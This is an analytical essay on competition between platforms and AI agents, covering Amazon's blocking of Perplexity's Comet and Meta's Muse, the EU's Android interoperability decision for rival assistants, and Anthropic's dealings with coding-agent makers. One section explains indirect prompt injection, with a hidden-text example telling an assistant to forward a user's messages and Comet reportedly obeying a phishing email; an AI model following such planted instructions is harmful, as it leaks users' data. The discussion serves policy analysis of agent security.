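Unlike a friend with a shopping list, Perplexity has a business to promote. It designs the Assistant and could one day take payment for steering its choices. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Superplatforms Are Strategically Compelled to Counteract AI Agents*, make the general point that a user's authorization neither proves that an agent serves the user nor gives it an unlimited right to enter a platform. They propose asking whether a platform's restrictions are narrowly fitted to a demonstrable risk, or whether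 they hamper competing agents while exempting the platform's own. By that test, Amazon could fairly require agents to identify themselves, but refusing every agent that did so would be much harder to defend.

Security seems not to have been Amazon's only concern. In November 2025, Amazon was also blocking ChatGPT-User, the program that fetches live information for ChatGPT, according to Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025). Fetching a product page does not put customers' passwords at risk and cannot result in a mistaken order.

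### Do platforms that sell attention have to resist agents?

Lin and colleagues suggest that platforms act this way because agents threaten their income. Large platforms earn money by holding people's attention and selling prominent placement, such as the top of a page of search results. An agent goes straight to what its user asked for, so advertisers lose their audience. The platform also learns less, because it sees the agent's final choice but not the hesitation that led to it. Eventually, sellers may pay the agent's developer for prominence instead of the platform.

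Lin and colleagues argue that a platform's usual defences fall short. Its own agent works only in its own store, while people want one that can also check a calendar or compare other shops. Charging for an API doesn't stop an agent that clicks through the ordinary website. They therefore expect some platforms to consider sabotage, such as adding page elements that confuse software but that people don't notice. They don't recommend this, and they describe it as possible rather than inevitable.

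Amazon has a lot to lose in this way. Its advertising business brings in $68.6 billion, nearly a tenth of its revenue, according to *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade* (Herrera, 2026). That business shows little sign of damage so far. Advertising grew by a disappointing 11% in the third quarter of 2026, but Jassy said outside agents were not the cause and that few customers shop through them.

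Other companies that sell advertising have opened their services to AI agents. Walmart, which like Amazon sells advertising on its site, agreed in October 2025 to let people buy its goods inside ChatGPT, and Etsy had done so weeks earlier. Booking.com and Spotify run apps in ChatGPT. The theory easily explains some of these cases. Booking.com, for example, earns a commission on a reservation however the traveller arrives. Walmart's decision is harder to explain, and suggests that companies have to weigh lost advertising against the new sales an agent brings.

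Suppose a store earns $2 on each sale and another $3 from advertisers whenever the customer browses its pages first. An outside agent that ignores advertisements places 100 orders, 80 of them for people who would have bought from the store anyway. The store loses $240 in advertising, gains $40 on the 20 extra sales and ends up $200 worse off. If 80 of the 100 orders were new, it would gain $160, lose $60 and come out $100 ahead. In general, with *s* the earnings on a sale, *a* the advertising lost on an order the store would have had anyway, and *q* the share of the agent's orders that are new, admitting the agent free of charge pays when

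*q* × *s* > (1 − *q*) × *a*.

A challenger can expect a high *q*, while Amazon should expect a low one because so many people already begin their shopping there. Even with a low *q*, Amazon need not keep agents out, since a charge of $2 per order would cover the store's loss in the first example. The attention argument is therefore a stronger reason to expect hard bargaining over price than to expect exclusion, and Lin and colleagues accept that sharing revenue could make cooperation last. A platform with its own agent has a further reason to resist a deal, because it can decide how much advertising that agent shows and keep the record of what customers asked for.

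### Contracts, blocks and the dispute over Muse

The August ruling found only that Amazon was unlikely to win its hacking claims on the evidence so far. The case went back to the trial court, where Amazon can add evidence and new claims. The appeals court noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service, and it did not order Amazon to give Comet access.

Amazon used both openings within two weeks of the September refusal. On 20 September it began blocking Muse, a new Meta agent that was shopping in its store, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the product. Bishop (2026) reported in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* that Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency. Users saw a notice that an unauthorized agent violated the conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon said Muse did not identify itself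 and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse can use such details without seeing them. Amazon evidently recognised Muse anyway, as it had once recognised Comet, so agents that click like people may be easier to detect than Lin and colleagues assume.

The next day, Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity that relies on contract law, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). Amazon's customers accepted its conditions, but Amazon is unlikely to sue them, so it has to show that Perplexity is also bound by those conditions or is responsible for leading customers to break them. Amazon also accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something contradicted by data from Perplexity's own servers. That accusation could matter more than the contract claim, because the court limited its holding to the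 facts before it.

Amazon has moved towards a deal with Meta. By October more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse, and Meta said shopping was its main use. Herrera reported on 25 November that the companies were discussing how to connect Muse to Amazon's store, and that the main difficulties were search results and advertising. Jassy had said that month that outside agents would have to offer a "fair exchange of value". Perplexity is much smaller than Meta and has less to offer Amazon in return.

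### Entry and equal treatment

No court in this case has considered whether Amazon favoured its own agent. The CFAA concerns unauthorised access to computers, so the appeals court would have reached the same decision if Amazon had never built an assistant. Its opinion mentions Amazon's AI products in only one sentence. If Amazon had won, it could have excluded rival agents whatever its reasons.

Perplexity's victory is narrow for the same reason. Comet may use Amazon's pages as a customer would, if Amazon fails to block it. Alexa for Shopping, by contrast, sits in the search bar, already has the customer's purchase history and payment details, and can change delivery instructions or pause a recurring order. The ruling does not require Amazon to give Comet a comparable position or a reliable way to perform the same tasks. Amazon could also redesign its pages in ways that happen to confuse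 Comet.

Perplexity would have to base a claim to equal treatment on competition law, and its prospects in America look poor. *Aspen Skiing* helps a rival when a monopolist has ended a profitable arrangement with it, but Amazon never had such an arrangement with Comet. Meta, by contrast, had carried ChatGPT on WhatsApp for more than a year before its ban took effect, which helped the European Commission's case. Keeping agents out also protects Amazon's advertising revenue, which gives Amazon a commercial reason for the block that does not depend on harming Perplexity. American courts have tended to treat such reasons as a defence.

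## Gemini's privileged access to Android

Comet could shop on Amazon because a desktop browser can open any page its user can. An agent on a phone has less freedom because each app runs in its own compartment, or sandbox, and only the operating system can let one app read or operate another. On Android, Google gives its own assistant, Gemini, several abilities of this kind that it withholds from assistants people install themselves. On 16 July 2026 the European Commission ordered Google to share them. Google replied that doing so on the Commission's terms would expose phone owners to fraud and spying, so the dispute is largely about how far security can justify unequal access.

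### One grocery order

To carry out a spoken request such as "Order everything on my shopping list," a phone assistant has to be activated, work out what the user means, act in other apps, and get enough computing power to finish the job.

Users can start Gemini without touching the phone by saying "Hey Google". A low-power chip, the digital signal processor, listens for those words even when the screen is off. Google has kept that chip closed to assistants that users install, according to Scott Morton (2026), in *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe*, a paper for the Brussels think tank Bruegel. Someone who prefers a rival assistant has to unlock the phone and open that assistant's app. Holding down the home button starts Google's own services and passes them whatever is on the screen.

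Gemini then has to find the list. Android has a shared store called AppSearch, where apps can put data for an assistant to read. Only the phone's default assistant may search it, and only one app can be the default at a time. A rival without that role has to ask the cook to paste in the list.

Gemini can place the order through App Functions, a system that lets app developers offer ready-made tasks such as "create a note". If the supermarket's app offers none, Gemini can use Computer Control, which opens the app in a separate virtual window and operates it as a person would, adding each item while the cook uses the phone for something else. A rival assistant with neither can write a shopping list, but the cook has to enter the order in the app.

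A grocery order may take an agent several minutes to complete. Gemini can keep working after the screen turns off, but Android may pause a rival agent when the user switches to another app, leaving the order half finished. Gemini can also use a model stored on the phone for small tasks such as speech recognition.

A gap at any one of these stages can be enough to make the rival uncompetitive, as Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a post on the publisher's competition law blog, points out. Arithmetic makes the point clearer. If *p*₁ to *p*₄ are the chances of getting through each stage once the assistant has reached it, the chance of completing the order is

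*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄.

An assistant that succeeds 98% of the time at each of four stages completes about 92% of orders. A rival that matches it at three stages but succeeds only 70% of the time when acting in another app completes about 66%. Even if the rival were perfect at the other three stages, it could not exceed 70%, so a better AI model would not make up for the missing permission.

A phone manufacturer can also preinstall a rival assistant and give it deeper access to the phone. Perplexity has such an arrangement with Samsung, including a spoken wake phrase, according to *Comments to the European Commission Regarding Its Proposed Measures for Interoperability* by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank that opposes the measures. The arrangement shows that an outside assistant can get deeper access in a way the manufacturer considers safe enough,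 but few start-ups can negotiate such a deal with Samsung.

### Eleven features, free of charge

Article 6(7) of the Digital Markets Act requires a gatekeeper to give outside companies "effective interoperability" with its operating system, meaning that their products can work properly with it. Access must be free and cover the same features that the gatekeeper's own services can use. Google must therefore give Gemini's rivals access to the Android features that Gemini can use.

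The Commission used a specification proceeding, which spells out how a gatekeeper must meet a duty, and did not accuse Google of breaking this rule. The outcome is binding but carries no fine (European Commission, *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android*, 2026). The Commission opened the proceeding, which had to end within six months, on 27 January, published draft measures on 27 April and adopted the decision in July. About 60% of mobile users in the EU have an Android device.

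The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, a set of questions and answers on the final decision, lists 11 features in four groups. Google may ask rivals to obtain a certificate before they use five of these features.

| Stage | Feature | What a rival assistant gains | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being called up | Long press on the home button or navigation bar | Opens over the current app and receives information about what is on screen | No |
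| | Always-on wake words | Answers to its own spoken name, even with the screen off | No |
| Seeing context | Central access to app data | Searches data that apps have stored on the phone and agreed to share | Yes |
| | Context-aware intelligence | Offers help unprompted, such as a booking number during a call | Yes |
| | Ambient data | Receives live input from the microphone, camera and screen | No |
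| Acting | Structured integration | Triggers ready-made tasks in other apps, including Gmail and Maps | Yes |
| | Screen automation | Operates another app in a virtual window | Yes |
| | System integration | Changes phone settings and controls media | Yes |
| Using resources | Google's on-device models | Uses them with the same performance as Google's services | No |
| | Its own on-device models | Runs them with the same hardware access as Google's models | No |
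| | Background execution | Keeps working while the user does something else | No |

According to Wolters Kluwer's post, 12 of the 13 features in the April draft remain. The number fell mostly because the Commission regrouped them. The draft listed proactive suggestions and links to Google's own apps separately. The Commission now describes rivals' suggestions under context-aware intelligence and access to Google's apps under structured integration.

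Rival assistants must get access as effective as Gemini's, on phones from other manufacturers as well as Google's own. Google may not make users go through extra settings to enable it, or reserve it for whichever app is the default assistant. It must document how each feature works and let developers test it. Users decide which assistants may use which features. The decision does not bind shops, so one that dislikes agents could still try to keep them out of its app, as Amazon did on its website.

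When Google adds a function to one of the 11 features, it must make that function available to rivals at the same time as to its own services. Without this rule, Google could give rivals access to Gemini's current functions but keep new ones for Gemini. The decision does not cover a new kind of feature that fits none of the 11, though Article 6(7) still applies to it.

Google has to make the changes in Android 18, by 1 August 2027. It has until Android 19, or 1 August 2028, to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at once. In the year between, someone who wants to activate a rival assistant by voice may have to give up "Hey Google". The extra year favours Gemini because people are less likely to try a new assistant if they have to replace the one they know.

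Even then, the chip may not have room for every assistant. The April draft allowed the chip's capacity to limit how many wake words could run at once and set no minimum number, according to Wolters Kluwer's *All for One, and One for None*. The draft had also set 1 January 2027 as the date for most features, so rivals must wait seven months longer under the final text.

### How a rival gets its certificate

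Either Google or an independent body can certify a rival. According to Wolters Kluwer's account of the text, Google approves the independent bodies, can revoke the certificates they issue, and appoints whoever hears appeals.

The criteria have to be transparent, objective, precise and non-discriminatory, and Google may not add commercial conditions. But the decision leaves Google to define the tests for some vague requirements. An assistant has to be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", and its developer has to keep up with newly discovered weaknesses in AI systems and have a process for checking its own systems. Outsiders can't easily judge whether an assistant is adequately hardened, because no known defence stops every attack. Google could choose a threshold that Gemini passes and a competitor narrowly fails.

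Another criterion requires reasoning advanced enough to interpret what users want and act on it autonomously. This has little to do with security. A simple agent that only ordered groceries might not qualify, although it would have less opportunity to do damage than a general-purpose assistant. The decision has a separate route for other services, but it is unclear whether that route would suit such an agent.

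Google must publish draft terms by 1 February 2027 and final terms by 1 May, when applications open. It then has four weeks to assess each application. A developer that applies on the first day should have an answer by 29 May, two months before the features must be available. If Google keeps to these dates, certification need not delay a well-prepared rival. The risk is that Google refuses an application or sets terms so demanding that a small developer never applies.

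Google may also temporarily suspend a certified assistant's access if Google has "a consistent body of evidence" of practices that could cause users severe and immediate harm. Some power of this kind is necessary, because an assistant that is emptying bank accounts can't be left running until a hearing. Wolters Kluwer's post objects that Google judges the evidence itself, and that its automated systems for detecting abusive apps have a record of false alarms. A mistaken suspension would do Google little harm and might send the rival's users to Gemini. A quick appeal to someone Google had not chosen would reduce that risk without slowing the response to a real attack.

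Rivals may also have a way around the certificate. Google's Dave Kleidermacher and Eugene Liderman, who work on Android security, write that the Commission requires a way for users to give an uncertified app access even to a restricted feature. If so, Google's power to exclude rivals depends partly on how that process is designed. A rival refused certification could still offer a usable product if users saw only a plain warning, but not if they had to get through a long series of alarming screens.

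### What changed from the Apple decision

In March 2025 the Commission specified how Apple must open the iPhone's operating system to other companies' connected devices, such as headphones and watches. It left Apple very little room to choose among them. Article 6(7) lets a gatekeeper take "strictly necessary and proportionate" measures to protect the integrity of its system. The Commission reasoned that lawmakers had considered and rejected cybersecurity and data protection as separate justifications.

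The Commission told Apple that access "cannot be left to the discretion of the gatekeeper". Apple could not refuse a company access merely because it distrusted that company, since nobody outside Apple could verify such a subjective judgement. Any protective measure had to apply equally to Apple's own services and be open to independent verification, and Apple had to notify the Commission at least four weeks before introducing it.

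The April draft for Android followed the same approach. It specifically barred Google from limiting access according to an app's purpose, as Wolters Kluwer's earlier post notes. By July, after a public consultation and further technical meetings with Google, the Commission had added certification. Several of the criteria are in effect tests of whether Google can trust the developer. Wolters Kluwer's later post calls this a blatant contradiction of the Apple decision, and the two texts are hard to reconcile unless agents pose a different kind of risk.

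The final text is also looser about how Google has to open each feature. For wake words, the draft required Google to create an API or open an existing one. The decision requires only that developers be able to register their own sound model. This gives Google freedom to redesign Android, and rivals care more about whether a feature works than about how it works. But any developer can call and test a documented API. Without one, the Commission may have to compare the speed and reliability of two assistants, and a difference can have an innocent cause. When several AI models share a phone's processor, low-priority tasks can slow down far more than the rest, so a small difference in how Android schedules them may make a rival's assistant look badly made.

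Outsiders will also see less of Google's progress than they would have under the draft, which called for public versions of all the company's compliance reports. The decision automatically requires a public version of only the final report on each feature. The others become public if the Commission asks for them.

### Are agents riskier than headphones?

Wolters Kluwer's post suggests that the Commission probably came to see agents as a different kind of risk. There are good grounds for that view, because an agent can send messages and spend money in apps that its developer did not write, as well as leak data. Badly designed headphones may leak conversations or notifications, but the damage is largely limited to the data they receive.

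An attacker can also hijack an agent without the developer's help. In an indirect prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that the agent will read, such as an email or a web page, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. For example, a recipe site could contain invisible text telling an assistant to forward the user's recent messages. Kleidermacher and Liderman (2026) put this attack among their main concerns in *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI*. The audits that Amazon cited against Comet describe much the same failure, with the agent obeying a phishing email. Even an honest company can build an agent that strangers can hijack, so it is reasonable to ask for evidence that an agent resists these attacks before giving it control of other apps, though the same demand would make little sense for most watches.

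This argument applies to Gemini as well, since it reads the same emails and web pages. It is a reason to strictly test every agent that can operate other apps, but not a reason for Google to run the test. Kleidermacher and Liderman reply that Google and the phone manufacturers have the best information about attacks and are accountable to users when something goes wrong. They want Google to keep the final say over approval, suspension and revocation. Their case is good for suspension, where speed matters and Google may be the first to notice an attack. It is less convincing for approval, because there is time for an outsider to decide and Google has an interest in the outcome.

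They also complain that independent bodies could admit apps "without any oversight by Google". That claim is hard to reconcile with Google's powers to approve those bodies and revoke their certificates, though it may be true of each individual assessment.

Kleidermacher and Liderman's criticism of ambient data is stronger. An app may need a certificate to dim the display, but it needs none to receive a continuous stream from the microphone, camera and screen. They call this hidden access for any unvetted app. "Hidden" is an overstatement, because the Commission requires the same consent and awareness as for Google's own services. But a scammer who has persuaded someone to install a fake banking helper can usually get them to press "allow" as well, so continuous recording has the strongest case for a certificate among the 11 features.

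The Commission's answer relies largely on users' consent. It adds that EU privacy and cybersecurity law still apply and that Google may take proportionate measures to protect its system. Ribera told reporters that consumers could be "absolutely reassured" about the privacy of their data (Hirst, 2026, *Consumers need not fear Google’s DMA privacy claims, EU’s Ribera says*). That assurance is too strong for software that acts on text written by strangers. Consent also works less well with agents than with ordinary apps, because a person asked to approve every step of a 20-item grocery order will soon stop reading the questions.

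A public standard would remove the conflict of interest. EPICENTER's *The DMA Compliance Trap* (2026), a briefing from a network of European think tanks, proposes open access to ordinary app functions but would require certification under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, for deep access to the system. Kleidermacher and Liderman note that the European standard for securing AI systems, released in December 2025, does not yet cover the risks specific to agents. Until a standard does, someone else has to write the tests, and Google's engineers may be best placed to do so because they know Android best.

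The companies raising these concerns have money at stake. *Google and Apple’s Anti-DMA Lobbying Strategy Goes All-in on Security and Privacy* (Colville, 2026) treats the emphasis on security as a lobbying strategy. In May, Apple (2026) filed a long submission against the Android draft, warning of accidental audio recording and conflicts with EU cybersecurity rules, although the measures concerned only its competitor's system. Several of the 12 experts who signed Google's August post work for firms that sell security testing or certification. Prompt injection is still a real risk, but these interests are a reason to have someone else run the tests.

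Google's position on manufacturers also weakens its case against independent certifiers. On the day of the decision, Google's *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans* said that assistants already use Android's capabilities safely, with phone makers helping to vet them. If Samsung can judge whether Perplexity's assistant is safe, a competent testing laboratory can probably learn to as well.

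### Cost and incentives

ITIF objected to the April draft, arguing that free access would impose heavy costs on Google that it could not recover, and that assistants running in the background would drain batteries and fill memory. The Commission has replied in part that phones need only do what their hardware already allows, so manufacturers don't have to add the listening chip to models that lack it. Google must also do the engineering itself rather than pass it to manufacturers. These answers address the price of phones, but not Google's own expense in building, documenting and supporting the connections. Google can still limit background activity to save battery, provided the limits also apply to Gemini.

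ITIF also contends that the Commission is regulating AI assistants, which it has never designated under the DMA, through a duty that concerns operating systems. The wording of Article 6(7) favours the Commission, because it gives providers of "services" in general rights over features that the operating system controls. ITIF would have Google offer only as much access as an equally efficient competitor needs, but the law refers to the same features that Google's services have. Both arguments are stronger as reasons to amend the law than as interpretations of it.

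ITIF's concern about free-riding, a version of the incentive argument for integration, deserves more weight, because competitors get each new function of the 11 features on the same day as Gemini. They still have to build their own assistants, and the decision does not give them the large models that Gemini runs on Google's servers. They can run their own models on the phone, but they can use only the on-device Google models that Google already makes available to other developers. Even so, the simultaneous-release rule is demanding, because Google has to prepare each function for outsiders before Gemini can have it.

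Article 6(7) is likely to delay new AI features in the EU. It requires Google to give rivals whatever access Gemini has, and Google could comply by giving Gemini less. *European Commission* (2026), from the technology blog Daring Fireball, raises this possibility and predicts that new system-level AI features will reach the EU late or never. MacRumors' *EU Orders Google to Give Rival AI Apps the Same Android Access* (2026) reports that the same rules will keep Siri AI, Apple's new assistant, out of the EU when the iPhone software iOS 27 launches. Apple sought an agreement with regulators before launching, whereas Google launched Gemini first and dealt with them later.

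Apple's choice is evidence that the rule disadvantages European users, though a company can also hold back a product to pressure a regulator. That tactic would hurt Google, because weakening Gemini on most of the EU's phones would give their owners a reason to try ChatGPT.

Scott Morton expects the rule to encourage innovation, because investors will put more money into new assistants if Google can't stop those assistants from reaching users. She compares Gemini's privileges to the payments, worth tens of billions of dollars a year, that Google made to have its search engine set as the default, which deprived other search engines of the queries they needed to improve. The comparison shows why waiting could be harmful, but not that the same thing is happening again. She acknowledges that it is unclear how, or whether, Google will try to shut out rival assistants, and that competition among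 them is arguably stronger than it was in the early days of search. Neither she nor ITIF measures how much the rule would change what companies invest.

In response to the July decision, ITIF (2026) warned of growing pressure on American policymakers to use Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows the United States to retaliate against foreign trade practices. This pressure may affect how firmly the Commission enforces the decision, but not whether Gemini's access is fair.

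### The court challenge and the first deadlines

On 28 September 2026 Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Google Ireland asked the EU's General Court to annul the Android decision in full or in part. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, lists the action as Case T-639/26. Google is separately challenging a second decision of 16 July, which requires it to share search data with competitors, according to Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data*. Some coverage, including Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026), put search first, so the two cases are easy to confuse. Google says the orders weaken privacy safeguards and create security risks.

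As with Meta's appeal over WhatsApp, Google's case does not by itself suspend the decision. The deadline for most of the features is 1 August 2027, ten months after Google filed its case, and the General Court usually takes longer than that to rule. Unless the court suspends the decision, Google will probably have to open those features before it knows whether the Commission was entitled to demand them.

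Google has begun to treat the measures as obligations. In August, Kleidermacher and Liderman wrote that the proceedings were entering the implementation phase and urged the Commission to consult security experts during it. Google must report regularly to the Commission for the first two years. The draft certification terms, due by 1 February 2027, will be rivals' first chance to see how Google intends to judge them.

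Google may find it harder to comply on other manufacturers' phones than on its own. The DMA also requires Google to show users a screen where they can choose a browser or search engine. Google said it could not control how manufacturers introduced the screen, which, according to Wolters Kluwer's earlier post, was not fully in place until about a year after the 2024 deadline.

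## Model providers that compete with their own customers

The European Commission's Android decision does not give rival assistants access to the large AI models that run on Google's servers. Developers without such a model usually rent one from a company that also sells agents. This conflict of interest is clearest in coding agents, which write and correct software. Anthropic sells its Claude models to the makers of several coding agents and competes with them through its own agent, Claude Code. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026), an economic model of this conflict, puts Claude Code's share of the market for AI programming tools at 54% in early 2026, and Anthropic's share of businesses' use of model APIs at 32%.

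### A coding agent on a rented model

Suppose a programmer asks Cursor, one of these coding agents, to fix a login page. Cursor sends the request to a model, along with some of the code and a list of actions the agent can take, such as opening a file or running a test. The model replies with a step, Cursor carries it out and sends back the result, and they repeat this until the tests pass. Developers call the software around the model a harness. When Cursor runs on Claude, it needs a response from Claude for every step, even if its harness is better than Anthropic's.

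The bill grows quickly because each round sends much of the earlier text again. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) prices Fable 5.2 at $8 per million tokens (words or parts of words) sent to the model and $40 per million it writes. A job that takes 50 rounds, with 40,000 tokens sent and 1,000 written in each, costs $16 for the tokens sent and $2 for those written, before any discount for repeated text.

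The provider also decides how fast the model answers, how much text it accepts at once, how many requests a customer may send per minute, and when that customer gets access to new models. A programmer who waits too long for a reply is likely to blame Cursor, since Cursor's name is on the screen.

Many agent developers reduce their dependence on any one provider by offering models from several, and Besanson notes that software for switching between providers is becoming common. But a harness tuned to one model may make new mistakes with another.

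### Windsurf and other cutoffs

In June 2025 Anthropic told Windsurf, a coding agent, that it was cutting off nearly all of Windsurf's direct capacity for the Claude 3.x models. Windsurf complained that it had less than a week's notice and said it had always been willing to pay (Cognition, *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability*, 2025). It bought some capacity from other suppliers, but not enough. It stopped offering the models directly to free users, who then needed their own API key to use them, and promoted Google's Gemini at a discount. According to The American Bazaar, Windsurf also had no direct access to Anthropic's new Claude 4 models, although Cursor, Devin and GitHub Copilot did.

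Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan confirmed that the company cut Windsurf's access to Claude mainly because OpenAI was reportedly buying Windsurf, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). "I think it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI," Kaplan said. He also mentioned a shortage of computing power. A shortage explains why Anthropic had to ration its models, but not why the cut fell so heavily on one paying customer. Van Klinken (2025), in *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic*, pointed out that Windsurf was still independent as far as outsiders knew.

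The purchase fell through. Cognition, which makes Devin, bought Windsurf instead, and on 16 July Windsurf's paying users regained direct access to Claude. This supports Kaplan's account. Anthropic kept supplying Cursor, Devin and GitHub Copilot, which all competed with Claude Code, so it seems to have cut Windsurf off because of who might own it. The episode is stronger evidence that Anthropic refused to supply a rival model developer than that it was protecting its own agent, though the effect on Windsurf's users was much the same.

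In August 2025 Anthropic also revoked OpenAI's access to the Claude API. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI had been using Claude to benchmark its own models and test their safety, and Anthropic said this broke its terms. In January 2026 staff at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, found that Claude no longer worked for them in Cursor. One of xAI's founders told them that, according to Cursor, this was a new policy Anthropic was applying to all its major competitors.

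Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers to use Claude "to build a competing product or service". Read literally, that could cover any coding agent, since all of them compete with Claude Code, yet Anthropic sells to several of their makers. In effect, Anthropic can choose when to enforce the clause. A start-up has to guess whether its supplier will come to see it as a competitor, which becomes harder as the supplier adds products.

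### Subscriptions and outside tools

API customers pay Anthropic for each token. Subscribers pay a flat monthly fee, up to $200, which covers the Claude app and Claude Code within limits. OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, let people use it with a Claude subscription by identifying itself to Anthropic's servers as Claude Code.

Anthropic blocked this in January 2026. One of its engineers, Thariq Shihipar, said that outside harnesses caused bugs Anthropic could not diagnose, and that users blamed the model for them. He also acknowledged that automatic filters had wrongly banned some accounts, which Anthropic was restoring. David Heinemeier Hansson, creator of the web framework Ruby on Rails, called the block "very customer hostile". Another developer thought Anthropic had been gentle with people abusing their subscriptions.

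In early April, Anthropic's subscriptions also stopped covering OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and similar tools. According to The Decoder (2026), users could pay by usage instead, and Anthropic gave them a one-time credit worth a month's subscription. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) quotes Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, saying that Anthropic was "prioritizing our customers using our products and API". In May, Anthropic announced that subscriptions would again cover outside tools, but only up to a separate monthly credit. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) describes developers' hostile reaction to the change.

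OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, who had by then joined OpenAI, complained that Anthropic had copied popular features into its own harness and then locked out the open-source one, according to TechDefused. The order of events is consistent with his complaint, but also with Anthropic being short of computing power while a new kind of tool used more and more of it.

The price difference between subscriptions and the API matters more for competition than the copying. A Claude Code user quoted by VentureBeat estimated that a month of use could easily have cost more than $1,000 through the API. An outside company that pays API prices can't profitably sell that user a $200 plan. It might still match Anthropic's price if most of its customers were light users. If one subscriber in ten uses $1,000 of tokens at API prices and the other nine use $50 each, the company pays an average of $145 per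 subscriber and has $55 left for other costs. If half the subscribers are heavy users, it pays an average of $525 and loses $325 per subscriber before other costs.

OpenCode attracts people who leave agents running overnight, so its customers probably resemble the second group. It launched its own $200 plan right after the January block, reportedly connecting to Claude through a business API. Under EU competition law, this problem is a margin squeeze if the supplier is dominant and leaves too little room between what it charges rivals and what it charges its own customers. Dominance would be hard to prove with a 32% share of API use. An authority would also want to know what the tokens cost Anthropic, since a flat fee that loses money on heavy users can still be profitable if enough light users subscribe.

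Anthropic has a sound reason to limit heavy use, but it could cap each account's total consumption, whichever harness the subscriber uses. A cap that applies only to outside harnesses gives Claude Code an advantage even when subscribers use the same amount of computing through either. Anthropic might justify some difference if outside harnesses waste computing that Claude Code saves, but then the extra charge should roughly match the waste.

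### OpenAI, Google and Microsoft

OpenAI took the opposite course. After the January block, it worked with OpenCode to let people use their ChatGPT subscriptions there, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). In May, as developers complained about Anthropic's new credit, OpenAI offered new business customers two free months of Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI had less to protect because Claude Code led the market, and it gained from every programmer who left Claude Code for OpenCode with a ChatGPT subscription. It may become less open if Codex takes the lead. Axios expects all providers to move away from unlimited use eventually, since they face the same costs.

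Google seems to have acted more harshly than Anthropic. In *Please stop banning paid Antigravity subscribers for using OpenClaw (Error 403)*, a thread on Google's developer forum, paying users of its coding tool Antigravity describe losing their accounts without warning after connecting outside agents. One asked Google to slow heavy users down instead of banning them. Another, banned for using OpenCode, suspected that Google was enforcing Anthropic's terms, because Antigravity also offers Claude models. The thread is evidence that some bans happened, but it has too few complaints to establish how common they were.

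Microsoft has favoured its own assistant, Copilot, by giving it more access to its software. Copilot works directly inside Windows, Teams and Office, while rival assistants can mostly only read from these programs, according to the economic consultancy Fideres. Microsoft has become more open in its choice of models, however, adding Claude to Copilot alongside OpenAI's models and agreeing to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. Microsoft can therefore use a competitor's models in Copilot while still limiting what that competitor's own assistant can do in its software.

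### When worse service pays

Besanson asks when a provider would gain by giving rival agents worse service than its own agents get. He measures service as a single number that combines the model's speed, its reliability, the amount of text it accepts and the features available. The provider sets one level for its own agents and another for rivals. Each improvement in service costs more to supply than the one before.

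The model needs several quantities:

- *α* is how much of an agent's quality depends on the model service, from 0 to 1.
- *m* is the provider's profit on each customer of its own agent.
- *S* is its own agent's market share, and *s* is the share of each rival.
- *p* is what a rival pays for API access.
- *ρ* is the chance that a rival is a customer at all, and *η* measures how strongly that chance responds to service.
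- *γ* measures how steeply the cost of service rises.

The provider first chooses the service for its own agent, *Q*. An improvement attracts customers in proportion to *α* × *S* × (1 − *S*), each worth *m*. The product *S* × (1 − *S*) is largest when the market is evenly divided, because the most customers are then close to switching. The provider improves its service until the gain equals the cost of a further improvement, *γ* × *Q*, which gives

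*Q* = *α* × *m* × *S* × (1 − *S*) / *γ*.

Improving a rival's service, *q*, has two effects on the provider. It draws customers away from the provider's own agent, at a cost of *α* × *m* × *S* × *s*. It also makes the rival more likely to remain an API customer, which is worth *p* × *ρ* × *η* / *q*. The provider stops where the second amount, less the first, equals the cost *γ* × *q*. Subtracting *q* from *Q* gives the gap in service:

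*Q* − *q* = (1/*γ*) × {*α* × *m* × *S* × [(1 − *S*) + *s*] − *p* × *ρ* × *η* / *q*}.

The first term in the braces is what the provider gains by drawing customers to its own agent, and the second is the API revenue it puts at risk. The provider discriminates when the first term is larger.

Take *α* = 0.8, *m* = 0.5, *S* = 0.5, *s* = 0.05, *γ* = 1, and *ρ* and *η* both 0.5. The provider gives itself service of 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.10. Improving a rival's service costs it 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.01 per unit in lost customers. At an API price of 0.02, the rival's service has to satisfy

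0.005/*q* − 0.01 = *q*,

so *q* is about 0.066, a third below what the provider gives itself. At a price of 0.15, the same equation gives 0.19, more than the provider's own level, so it has no reason to discriminate. The change comes at a price of 0.044. A provider that earns enough from its rivals wants them to do well.

Two of the model's simplifications bias its result in opposite directions. It treats *p* as a fixed fee for each rival, but real providers charge by the token, so a programmer who moves from Cursor to Claude Code may stop generating API revenue for Anthropic. The model omits that loss and therefore overstates the gain from poaching customers. It also assumes that rivals can see what service they are getting before they decide whether to buy. If rivals can't tell that their answers arrive slightly late, few will leave, *η* will be close to zero, and discriminating will be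 more profitable.

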